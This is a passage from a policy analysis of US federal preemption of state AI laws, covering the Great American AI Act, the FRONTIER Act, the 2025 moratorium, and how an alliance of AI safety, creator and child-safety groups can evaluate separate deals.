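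His harder example is the American constitution, which accepted slavery in order to form the union. He asks whether the framers, given what they knew, could have believed in good faith that the union would help to end slavery. If their best judgment was that it would help to maintain slavery, the compromise was rotten. If they honestly expected it to help end slavery, it also matters how long that would take. Margalit sets the limit at one generation, because he rejects sacrificing people alive now for those who come later. James Madison defended the clause that protected the slave trade for twenty years by pointing out that the old arrangement had no end date. Margalit thinks this comparison is not enough.

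In the lecture, Margalit permits a rotten compromise only when nothing else would prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation. His later book seems stricter. According to Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise*, the book compares a single rotten clause to a cockroach that spoils a whole bowl of soup. Commonweal found this absolute version ambiguous, since Margalit treats deals with some inhuman regimes as more acceptable than deals with others.

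On Margalit's definition, a compromise is rotten if it sets up or protects an order of cruelty and humiliation. A deepfake law without audits does neither, so leaving out a catastrophic risk does not make an AI deal rotten. Nearly every statute leaves nearly every danger unaddressed, and a rule against doing so would forbid almost all legislation. The deal is incomplete, and should be judged by whether it makes the missing law easier or harder to get.

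One could reasonably object that the definition is too narrow, because Margalit was thinking of tyranny and slavery, and human extinction would be worse than either. This is a reason to care a great deal about the probability of catastrophe, which a group can do by setting S high, but refusing a bill that leaves that probability unchanged would not protect anyone either.

The case changes if the bill displaces the state laws that now bind frontier developers and doesn't replace them. The signatories would then be increasing the danger to people who have no part in the negotiations, including those not yet born. Such a deal isn't rotten in Margalit's sense, as nobody intends to degrade anyone, but his question about good faith still applies. If the safety group's staff wrote down that p(a) was lower than p(r) and C was large, its leaders cannot later say that they expected the bill to help.

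The deal closest to Margalit's definition would run the other way, with safety advocates trading away protections for deepfake victims. Sexual deepfakes deliberately humiliate identifiable women and children on a large scale. Private abuse is not a political order, but a law that protected the abusers would begin to look like one. Suppose AI companies offered safety advocates strict audits in exchange for a clause that stopped states from punishing the makers of nudify apps and stopped victims from suing. The advocates might decide that the audits would do far more good than the clause would do harm, but the students in the pictures would bear that harm without having been consulted. Allies could agree at the start that neither will accept a clause that takes away a victim's existing remedy, whatever the other side offers.

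## Reading the preemption clause

Allies can promise never to trade away a victim's existing remedy, but to keep that promise they have to know which remedies a bill would remove. Press releases usually describe a preemption clause by its purpose, while a court will go by its wording, so negotiators should read the text themselves. Five steps cover most of the work:

1. Find the subject, such as "development" or "incident reporting". The bill's definitions can make it wider than it sounds.
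2. Look for a floor or a ceiling. A floor needs some comparison, such as "less protective than this Act". Without one, the clause is a ceiling.
3. Read the savings clauses, which list the state laws that survive, and any conditions attached to them.
4. Note the expiry date and check whether the federal duties end on the same day. If the bar on state laws lasts longer than the duties, nobody regulates the subject in between.
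5. Ask who decides disputes. The courts do, unless the bill gives the job to a federal agency.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026, with the support of two more members from each party. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so instead of introducing it whole they split it up, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. The June wording still matters because its bar on state laws was wider, and AI companies may ask for it again.

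The draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) quotes the draft's definition of development, which covers what a developer does before deployment: setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no direct precedent. Some commentators think the phrase would cover only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI, doubts this. He expects judges to consider what a state law does, regardless of its wording. One of his examples is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which federal law barred states from regulating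 how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court held that federal law displaced the sales ban because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. By the same reasoning, a state rule on selling AI products could be preempted if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train their models.

Federal frontier safety rules would have replaced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) calls this "federalizing" the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal rules.

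The draft would have displaced AB 2013, the California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office objected that AB 2013 applies to developers of every size, while the draft would require transparency only from the largest. But the federal duties concerned catastrophic risk, so novelists would have lost the summaries and received nothing in their place. The office also listed copyright among the laws the draft would preserve. That would help novelists little, because copyright is federal law and states cannot grant their own version of it. States can still make developers disclose their training data, and the draft would have stopped them.

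Most state laws on digital replicas would probably have survived, because they are aimed at people who publish a replica or companies that offer one, and the draft's savings clauses protected rules on deployment and use, generally applicable laws, and common-law claims. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) disagrees, arguing that protections for voices and likenesses regulate development because the only way to stop a model from copying an artist is to train it not to or to remove the artist's work from the training data. But a company can also refuse requests that name a singer, or compare finished audio with a list of protected voices, without changing the model. The argument is stronger for openly released models, since anyone who downloads one can delete such filters.

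Campaigners on sexual deepfakes had more to lose. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced part of a Texas law that prohibits developing an AI system in order to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. A law against publishing those images would have survived, because it applies to everyone. The draft would also have displaced part of SB 942, California's watermarking law for AI systems with more than a million monthly users, in favor of voluntary federal standards.

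The bar would have expired after three years, which Trahan's office presented as a way to make Congress return to the subject. Bullock thinks the greater loss would have been the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be harder to deny. For example, the draft would have prevented California from acting on the report Governor Newsom's agencies delivered in November.

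Courts would have decided which state laws the clause preempted, in suits brought by the federal government as well as companies. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. An unclear clause helps the challenger, because a judge can suspend a state law while the case continues.

Bullock judged the draft harmful overall because of its preemption clause, but he still calls it the best federal framework proposed for frontier AI. It would have let federal officials license auditors and set minimum standards for their work. Illinois lets AI companies choose and pay their own auditors under vague standards, so he expects auditors there to compete by being lenient. He said preemption would be reasonable if federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports displaced only state rules on the same subjects.

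### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan came close to that trade in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. Section 9 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would displace state law on only three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and reports of safety incidents to government. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind.

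On those three subjects, section 9(b) is a ceiling. States could not "adopt or enforce" any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, even a stronger one. "New" could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or only duties that a state creates after the bill passes, in which case SB 53 would survive. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so states should not count on the second reading.

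The savings clauses cover generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, laws that protect minors, and the states' own purchase and use of AI. The preemption clause's narrow list of subjects protects more state laws than the savings clauses do. AB 2013 would survive because the summaries it requires have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and so would SB 942 and the states' laws on digital replicas. State whistleblower protections would also survive, which is important because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

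Section 9 would stop California from requiring the outside evaluators and wider incident reports that Newsom's agencies have studied. A kill-switch rule is outside the three subjects and would probably survive. A developer could argue that the rule conflicts with section 8, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But section 8 excludes only other federal officials from that power.

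The incident-reporting subject in the preemption clause goes beyond catastrophes, because it includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation". If users got around an image generator's safeguards and made thousands of fake nudes of adults, section 9 might bar a state from requiring the developer to report it. The exception for minors should save a state reporting rule about images of children. Campaigners who want developers to report regular totals of deepfakes and frauds would have to get that duty into the federal bill.

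Section 9 also protects more companies than the bill regulates. It shields any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, but the federal duties apply only to models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The duty to write a safety plan and hire an auditor applies only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that had spent billions but sold almost nothing would not have to do either, and no state could require it to. The Under Secretary of Commerce who administers the law could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so the gap could grow as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. The sponsors could fix this by limiting preemption to developers that have the matching federal duty.

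Section 9 has no expiry date. States would lose less than under the June draft, but the loss would last until Congress changed the law. The section also does not say who settles disputes, which leaves them to the courts. States might prefer that to a decision by the Commerce Department, since Bullock describes the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, as generally skeptical of concerns about AI safety.

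### The November rewrite and the Senate draft

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a new version that turns section 9(b) into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29.

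The clause's most important omission is a rule for comparing a state law with the federal one. Suppose the federal law requires every large developer to report an incident within 72 hours, and a state requires a report within 24 hours but only from companies with high revenue. The state law has a stricter deadline but narrower coverage. The state could lose its shorter deadline if judges compare the laws as a whole, whereas comparing them duty by duty would hold each company to the stricter rule that applies to it. Safety groups should ask for wording that requires the duty-by-duty comparison.

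A floor also gives AI companies less reason to accept audits, because it does not offer them a single national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill, which still had a ceiling. Its absence is weak evidence of its views, but it does not suggest that the industry will accept a bill that offers it less. If passed, Trahan's rewrite would restrict the states much less than the July version, but it may have more trouble winning four Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

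*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the Senate's own draft. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

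Nobody had published the text as of September 14, so campaigners could not yet tell which state laws it would preempt. Cruz said he was working on biological and nuclear threats, which might suggest a narrow preemption clause like the one in section 9. But "state AI laws" could include AB 2013 and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and a power to block unsafe models would not make up for a writer or singer losing those protections. The Republican negotiators will lose control of the Senate in January, so the terms may change before the text is published.

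The table compares the four proposals.

| State laws on | Great American AI Act (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate draft (September) | Trahan's rewrite (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | Fall for three years | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports fall, with no end date, but others probably survive | Probably fall, to an unknown extent | Survive where they are stronger than the federal rule |
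| Digital replicas and deepfakes | Mostly survive, but duties on how developers build models fall | Survive, except perhaps developers' reports about deepfakes of adults | Unknown | Survive |
| Training data | AB 2013 falls for three years | AB 2013 survives | Unknown | AB 2013 survives |

### A safety bill from the creators' side

As far as their terms are known, none of the four proposals gives performers a right over their voices or provides for writers to be paid for training data, so they cover only part of what creators' groups want.

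The authors' association in the earlier example gained 2 from a safety bill that displaced no state law. It would keep that gain under the FRONTIER Act, which leaves California's training-data law in place. Under the June draft, it would lose that law, which it valued at 12, for three years. Even if it counted a temporary loss as only a quarter of a permanent one, it would lose 3 and gain 2, leaving it worse off by 1. During those years it also could not win a replacement for AB 412, the bill that failed in Sacramento in August.

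Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, gave creators a useful test when he opposed the June draft. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he told Roll Call. By that test, a frontier safety bill that does nothing for creators should preempt none of the laws that protect them. Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act meets this test almost completely.

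The July text is therefore less of a worry for creators than what might happen to it later. If the House passed a narrow clause and the Senate a broad one, they would have to agree on a single text, probably in a hurry. Creators could ask now for a savings clause that names state laws on training data, voices and likenesses. Safety advocates would give up almost nothing, since none of those laws regulates catastrophic risk, and creators would have a reason to support the rest of the bill.

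AI companies would resist including training data, and Trahan's office has already argued that AB 2013 burdens small developers. The sponsors could answer that objection by exempting small developers from disclosure while keeping the duty for the companies writers are most likely to sue.

### Dividing the work between Washington and the states

On a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a general rule for clauses like these. He argued that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep their authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

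Fiefia's proposal divides authority by type of harm, while the June draft divided it by stage of production. His approach is easier to apply to deepfakes. A developer can reduce fake nudes by changing the training data, adding a filter to the finished product, or both. Under the June draft, a state could have required the filter but perhaps not the change in training. Under Fiefia's rule, it could require either, because the harm is a deepfake. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act also divides authority mostly by harm, so it displaces fewer of the laws that deepfake campaigners care about.

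His rule would cause difficulties too. He plans to bring back a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The July version of section 9 would probably bar the reporting requirement, and the protocol requirement too if the protocols concern catastrophic risks, so he would be giving up much of his own bill. He defends such state laws as a response to Congress's failure to act, which suggests that he would leave catastrophic risk to Washington only after Congress had passed a law on it. Safety advocates should put the same condition on any division of labor, because otherwise the states would stop regulating a risk that nobody else regulates.

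The panel also shows why a negotiator has to check the text. Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act" and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit was in the June draft, but the July bill's preemption provision has no time limit, so his objection applies to it more strongly.

Fiefia's list of state subjects does not include copyright or training data. Performers are on the list but might not want to be, because a song with a cloned voice is available in every state at once. A national right of the kind the NO FAKES Act would create is more useful to a record label than a collection of state rights. Victims of intimate deepfakes would probably prefer Fiefia's division, because states have acted on their behalf more often than Congress has.

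Matt Schruers, the president of CCIA, argued on the same panel for one national standard. He said conflicting state rules can be impossible to follow, citing online safety laws that require a website to verify users' ages but restrict the information it can use to do so. He also warned that states might define AI products differently, and that small businesses would find the costs hardest to bear and might stop offering services in some states. CCIA has estimated, based on its own assumptions, that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

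These arguments are much stronger for some subjects than for others. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few of them concern frontier safety. New York's RAISE Act is closely modeled on California's SB 53, so a developer that must already comply with SB 53 faces little extra conflict. Schruers's example comes from online safety, which the FRONTIER Act leaves to the states. He could make a better case on deepfakes, where nearly every state has its own law, but members of Congress would find those laws the hardest to override.

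Obernolte and Trahan made a different argument for national rules when they released the June draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their point that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. That is a good reason to protect people in states without a frontier safety law. But a floor would protect them equally well, so the argument supports a ceiling only if the sponsors also accept Schruers's point about costs.

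Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest protections that any state has passed. He would not add a broad preemption clause, because courts already apply conflict preemption. If a company cannot obey both a state law and a federal law, or if the state law defeats the purpose of the federal one, the federal law prevails even when Congress has not mentioned preemption. He argues that strong federal rules would give companies a common standard, and states would lose only the provisions that directly conflict with it.

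Butler's approach would suit safety advocates but give them little that is new. The strongest state rules on frontier models are modest, and the FRONTIER Act already goes further by licensing independent verifiers and allowing emergency orders to stop a model. Writers would gain more, because matching the strongest state rule would give them at least a national version of AB 2013.

Butler's approach is hardest to apply to deepfakes and digital replicas, where people disagree about which state law is strongest. A law that makes platforms remove a replica within hours protects the person it depicts better than one that first gives the uploader a hearing, but it protects satire and political speech less well. Congress would have to choose between them, and civil-liberties groups would oppose the version that performers and victims wanted. A safety group can avoid that dispute by endorsing the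 approach only for frontier models and training data, and leaving the choice among deepfake laws to the groups those laws affect.

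## Keeping allies when one is offered a separate deal

An alliance that leaves each group in charge of its own subject keeps its members out of one another's disputes, but it is also easier to divide. A trade association that wants to displace state AI laws can find the member whose support matters most to undecided legislators and offer to spare the few laws that member cares about, leaving the others to fight on without it.

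The industry usually loses little from such an exemption. A company that builds frontier models can accept Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers' voices, more easily than different audit rules in many states. The alliance member offered the exemption has to decide whether it is worth more than what the alliance could win by staying together.

### How good a separate offer has to be

Suppose a federal bill would displace every state AI law. Creators' groups value their state laws against voice clones at 10. If the alliance blocks the bill, they keep those laws and later get a joint bill with their allies, which they value at 6. If it fails, they get nothing. They put the chance of blocking the bill at 50%, so holding out is worth 0.5 × (10 + 6) = 8.

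The sponsor then offers to exempt voice-clone laws if creators drop their opposition. The exemption would be worth the full 10 if it survived, but companies would challenge it in court. If the courts would uphold it with probability r, the offer is worth 10r, which beats holding out only if r is above 0.8. Creators should therefore turn down even an exemption that their lawyers give a 70 percent chance of surviving.

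This assumes that the bill is sure to pass once creators stop opposing it, and that their former allies abandon the joint bill. If those allies could still block the bill one time in five, creators would keep their state laws in those cases, and r would only have to exceed 0.75. Changing other assumptions makes a bigger difference.

| Creators' expectations | Value of holding out | Offer is better if r is above |
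|---|---|---|
| Alliance blocks the bill 50 percent of the time | 8 | 0.8 |
| Alliance blocks it 70 percent of the time | 11.2 | No exemption is good enough |
| Alliance blocks it 30 percent of the time | 4.8 | 0.48 |
| Alliance blocks it 20 percent of the time | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Alliance blocks it 50 percent of the time, but the joint bill then has only an even chance | 6.5 | 0.65 |

With these numbers, an alliance can break up quickly. If child-safety groups in the same position hear that creators are leaving, and expect the chance of blocking the bill to fall to 20 percent, they should accept an exemption with a one-in-three chance of surviving in court. The sponsor needs to make only one good offer and can then offer the remaining groups less. A rumor that the first group is negotiating may be enough to start the breakup.

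The members left behind can lose far more than the departing one gains. Suppose a safety group also values its state laws at 10 and the joint bill at 6. If creators leave, the chance of blocking the bill falls to one in five and the joint bill disappears, so the safety group's expected value drops from 8 to 2. With r at 0.9, creators gain only 1.2. The safety group would do better to offer them something worth 2 or 3, such as lobbying for a clause on training data, than to lose them, but it can do so only if it hears about the sponsor's offer before they accept.

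### The 2025 moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to an analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, states could still have passed such laws but not enforced them. The analysis's examples of affected laws include those that let victims sue over AI-made sexual images, those on deepfakes in political advertising and, possibly, those on digital replicas of performers.

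The clause threatened so many laws that it united groups with little else in common. SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and about 30 other organizations defended state laws on deepfakes and training data in a letter sent the next day, the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They also defended proposals against biased AI, which matter little to most musicians. They argued that Congress usually enacts baseline federal protections before it displaces state rules, and that this bill had none. Child-safety groups, unions, consumer groups and ARI also opposed the moratorium. So did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposes the NO FAKES Act that SAG-AFTRA wants.

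Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he first proposed barring states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband fund, and that a later version applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the commerce secretary could still threaten to withhold all of a state's broadband money.

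Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four of them could remove the moratorium by voting with the Democrats. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was preparing an amendment to do this, but she dropped it after reaching an agreement with Cruz on Sunday, June 29, according to Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025). Under the agreement, the moratorium would last five years instead of ten and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. Blackburn said the change would protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

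Reason quotes the exemption's condition, which let states apply the listed laws to AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary that the Institute for Law & AI published that night, concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would probably lose their protection. The ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI systems, so its burden on them is disproportionate almost by definition. A comma before the condition also suggested that it applied to every law on the list, not only to the last item, common law.

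The new text was also worse because it applied this test of burden to "generally applicable" laws, which cover AI along with everything else. Earlier versions had exempted those laws without the test. Under the compromise, a privacy law or an ordinary negligence claim might fail it. Arnold and Bullock also expected any company facing enforcement to be able to sue to stop it. On their reading, r was below one half, well short of the 0.8 that creators needed in the example.

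The free-market R Street Institute saw the compromise more favorably. In *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, it argued that generally applicable laws already covered many consumer protections and that the amendment simply named a few more. That describes the list accurately, but creators feared the condition attached to it. A court would have had to decide what the condition meant, and a state attorney general might hesitate to enforce a law while that case continued.

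By Monday, the groups the exemption was supposed to satisfy had rejected it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects their statements. Songwriters of North America (SONA) objected that any moratorium would weaken future protections as well as existing ones, so even a perfect exemption for the ELVIS Act would not have satisfied it. In a letter quoted in its statement, SONA said state legislation was songwriters' only immediate way to fight unauthorized use of their work and identities.

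The child-safety group Common Sense Media had worked with both senators for years on a national law to protect children online, but it complained that they had written the text without its input and released it late at night. ARI chose the ELVIS Act as its example of a law the compromise would fail to protect, although that law does nothing about catastrophic risk. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) made the same objection to the wording in a letter to Senate leaders.

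Blackburn withdrew her support that day. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025). At 4:24 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, the Senate adopted her amendment to remove the moratorium, 99 to 1 (Senate Press Gallery, *Tuesday, July 1, 2025*, 2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

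Cruz must therefore have voted for the amendment himself, so the margin shows that supporters of the moratorium had given up, not that 99 senators opposed preemption. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that he withdrew the compromise and blamed "outside interests", after saying that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. He did not mention the Republican state officials who had opposed the moratorium, including 17 governors. Republican senators may have listened to those governors more than to unions or safety groups.

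The groups' unity still made a difference to Blackburn, because she had justified the deal as protection for creators and children. Cruz had won her over, but not the groups she spoke for. If a leading record label or child-safety group had praised the compromise on Monday morning, she would have had a reason to stay with it. The RIAA, which represents the record labels, praised her and Cantwell after the vote (RIAA, 2025).

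Blackburn wrote in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* that states had every right to act until Congress passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act and a privacy law. KOSA would give online platforms new duties to protect minors. Her list did not mention frontier models, so Congress could meet all her conditions without giving safety advocates anything.

### Pressure on state laws

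Trump next acted against state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force against them. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). This partly restored the link between broadband money and state AI laws that 99 senators had voted to remove five months earlier.

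Alan Butler of EPIC answered that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He may well be right, but a lawsuit can make a state less willing to keep its law before any court decides. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Before a court ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements. Colorado may have had other reasons for the change, since the original act had many critics in the state.

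The White House intervened even earlier against Utah's frontier safety bill, telling the state's Republican Senate leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, so Republican voters evidently did not punish him for defying the White House.

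Pressure of this kind makes the next offer more attractive, even though it gives an ally nothing. Suppose the lawsuits reduce the value creators place on their state laws from 10 to 6. Holding out is then worth 0.5 × (6 + 6) = 6. A federal exemption that also ended the lawsuits would still be worth 10 if it worked, so creators should accept it once r is above 0.6. An alliance that helps states defend one another's laws in court therefore also protects itself against later offers.

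On March 20, 2026, the White House released a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*, states would keep their usual powers to protect children and consumers, prevent fraud, control where companies build AI infrastructure and govern their own use of AI. That list could give some relief to child-safety groups and victims of voice-clone fraud, but it did not mention state rules on frontier developers. The framework therefore threatened AI safety advocates more than these allies, whether or not the White House meant to divide them.

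Blackburn's own proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, went further in trying to assemble a coalition. She released it early in 2026 as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* (Zweifel-Keegan) lists her four priorities as children, creators, communities and what conservatives see as censorship of their views by AI models. For communities, the draft would make data center operators pay for the energy and water infrastructure they need. It would give companies the "one rulebook for AI" they want and, in return, offer something on each of the four priorities. Blackburn still called it a discussion draft that September in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (2026).

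### The trade of June 2026

On June 8, 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating with Blackburn over a smaller version of the same exchange. Congress would preempt some state AI laws, and in return the White House would support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores do more to verify users' ages. The three bills matched Blackburn's public conditions of the previous summer fairly closely, except that age verification had replaced the privacy law.

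Blackburn's office said the package would not be a "blanket" preemption and would override state laws only on the subjects it covered. On that description, California's frontier safety law would have survived. Child-safety groups and creators would have given up their own state laws in exchange for the new federal ones, while safety advocates would have lost nothing.

It is hard to see why AI companies would concede much for a clause that left state rules on model developers in place. Other accounts described broader preemption. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported a three-year block on state AI regulation, though Axios attributed the three-year period to the Great American AI Act. Two weeks later, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that factions within the White House disagreed about how much to preempt. Until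 they settled that, no ally could tell whose state laws the deal would override.

The White House consulted the groups separately. Zweifel-Keegan reports that officials met conservative organizations, including the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, together with RAINN. They reportedly met Apple, Meta, Google and xAI in other meetings. Neither list includes a performers' union or an AI safety group, though the lists may be incomplete. Meta's attendance doesn't show that it supported the trade. It had an obvious interest in the child-safety terms, and in August it agreed to a settlement with the states over harm to minors that could cost it about $17 billion.

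Child-safety groups were being offered the law they had sought for years but, according to Axios, were still uncomfortable with preempting state laws. Creators' groups had less reason to make such a trade, because the NO FAKES Act cleared committee on its own ten days after the first report of the talks. The Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) urged the full Senate to pass the bill as soon as possible and did not ask for it to be part of a larger deal.

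The package offered safety advocates nothing. Their main preemption dispute that month was over the Great American AI Act. In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the act's three-year freeze. Blackburn's negotiation threatened safety advocates indirectly, because she could give away the preemption they hoped to trade for audits.

Some of the strongest objections came from people who wanted preemption. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, conceded that the trade was a rare opportunity for sponsors of children's bills that had stalled in the Senate. It still urged the White House to reject the trade because it believed the children's and digital-replica bills would take away Americans' freedom to speak online. Stan reported that other free-speech groups objected too.

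The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, regards the Senate's removal of the 2025 moratorium as a mistake. In its *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026), policy manager Ash Johnson said that pairing preemption with the other bills "could sabotage the ongoing debate" on each subject. She said Congress should preempt state AI laws separately and keep working on the flaws in the other three bills.

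The free-speech objections support Johnson's warning about combining the bills. But the order she proposes would give AI companies what they want first and leave campaigners to ask for their bills afterward, when they would have nothing to trade. Campaigners could keep the issues separate, as she advises, but reverse the order, which is roughly what happened.

Conservatives who supported the package hoped it would help Republicans in the midterms. Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, expected Blackburn to introduce a bill soon. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Blackburn was seeking the Republican nomination for governor of Tennessee and wanted Trump's endorsement. A sponsor facing an election may accept weaker terms than the groups she speaks for would, so they should allow for that when she tells them a deal is the best available.

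By December the parts of the package had gone separate ways.

| Part | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act | The House passed a package with its own version, without the duty of care that the Senate wanted, on June 29. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate version on August 5. Rand Paul blocked quick passage on September 30. |
| NO FAKES Act | The Judiciary Committee approved it, but the Senate had not voted on it. |
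| Age verification | The committee's text of the Kids Online Safety Act ordered only a study of verification by devices and operating systems. |
| Preemption of state AI laws | Congress had not enacted it. |

In August, the House and Senate still had to reconcile their versions of the children's online safety legislation (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). PYMNTS had reported the same obstacle in June (*House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In a September column, Blackburn asked for floor votes on KOSA and NO FAKES but did not mention the exchange with the White House.

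The allies cannot claim much credit for this outcome. The House and Senate disagreed about the duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms from their design. White House officials disagreed among themselves about preemption, and there was little time left. Other routes also made the trade less attractive. In June, Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin tried to attach the DEFIANCE Act on sexual deepfakes to the annual defense bill. On November 3, 45 attorneys general endorsed the Senate version of KOSA, which would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. Child-safety groups that can hope for KOSA without preemption have little reason to accept preemption in exchange for it.

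Democrats take over both chambers in January, so Blackburn's trade is unlikely to return in the same form. Trump still has a veto and wants to override state AI laws, so another sponsor will probably offer a similar trade.

### Promises that allies can keep

Allies can agree in advance on how a member will respond to a separate offer, beginning with a small number of red lines. The Human Artistry Campaign's principle that a federal baseline must come before preemption is a good start, but Congress could set a baseline for voices by passing the NO FAKES Act and then displace state laws on every other AI subject. Creators would have their baseline, but safety advocates would lose California's frontier law.

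The allies can agree to protect specific subjects. Each member names one or two, such as voices, intimate images, training data or frontier safety, and no member supports a bill that displaces state laws on any named subject unless the same bill gives at least equal protection on that subject. A lawyer can check a bill's text against this rule in an afternoon. Members should keep the list short, because if every group names ten subjects, the agreement will rule out almost any bill and members will soon ignore it.

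Red lines are useful only if someone checks the bill against them before the vote. Arnold and Bullock published their commentary at 9:55 on Sunday evening, and the Senate voted about 30 hours later. Their analysis let ARI and others explain on Monday why the exemption would not save the ELVIS Act. An alliance should not rely on outside lawyers being available on a Sunday, and can instead pay a few lawyers to read any draft that touches a red line and report to all members at the same time.

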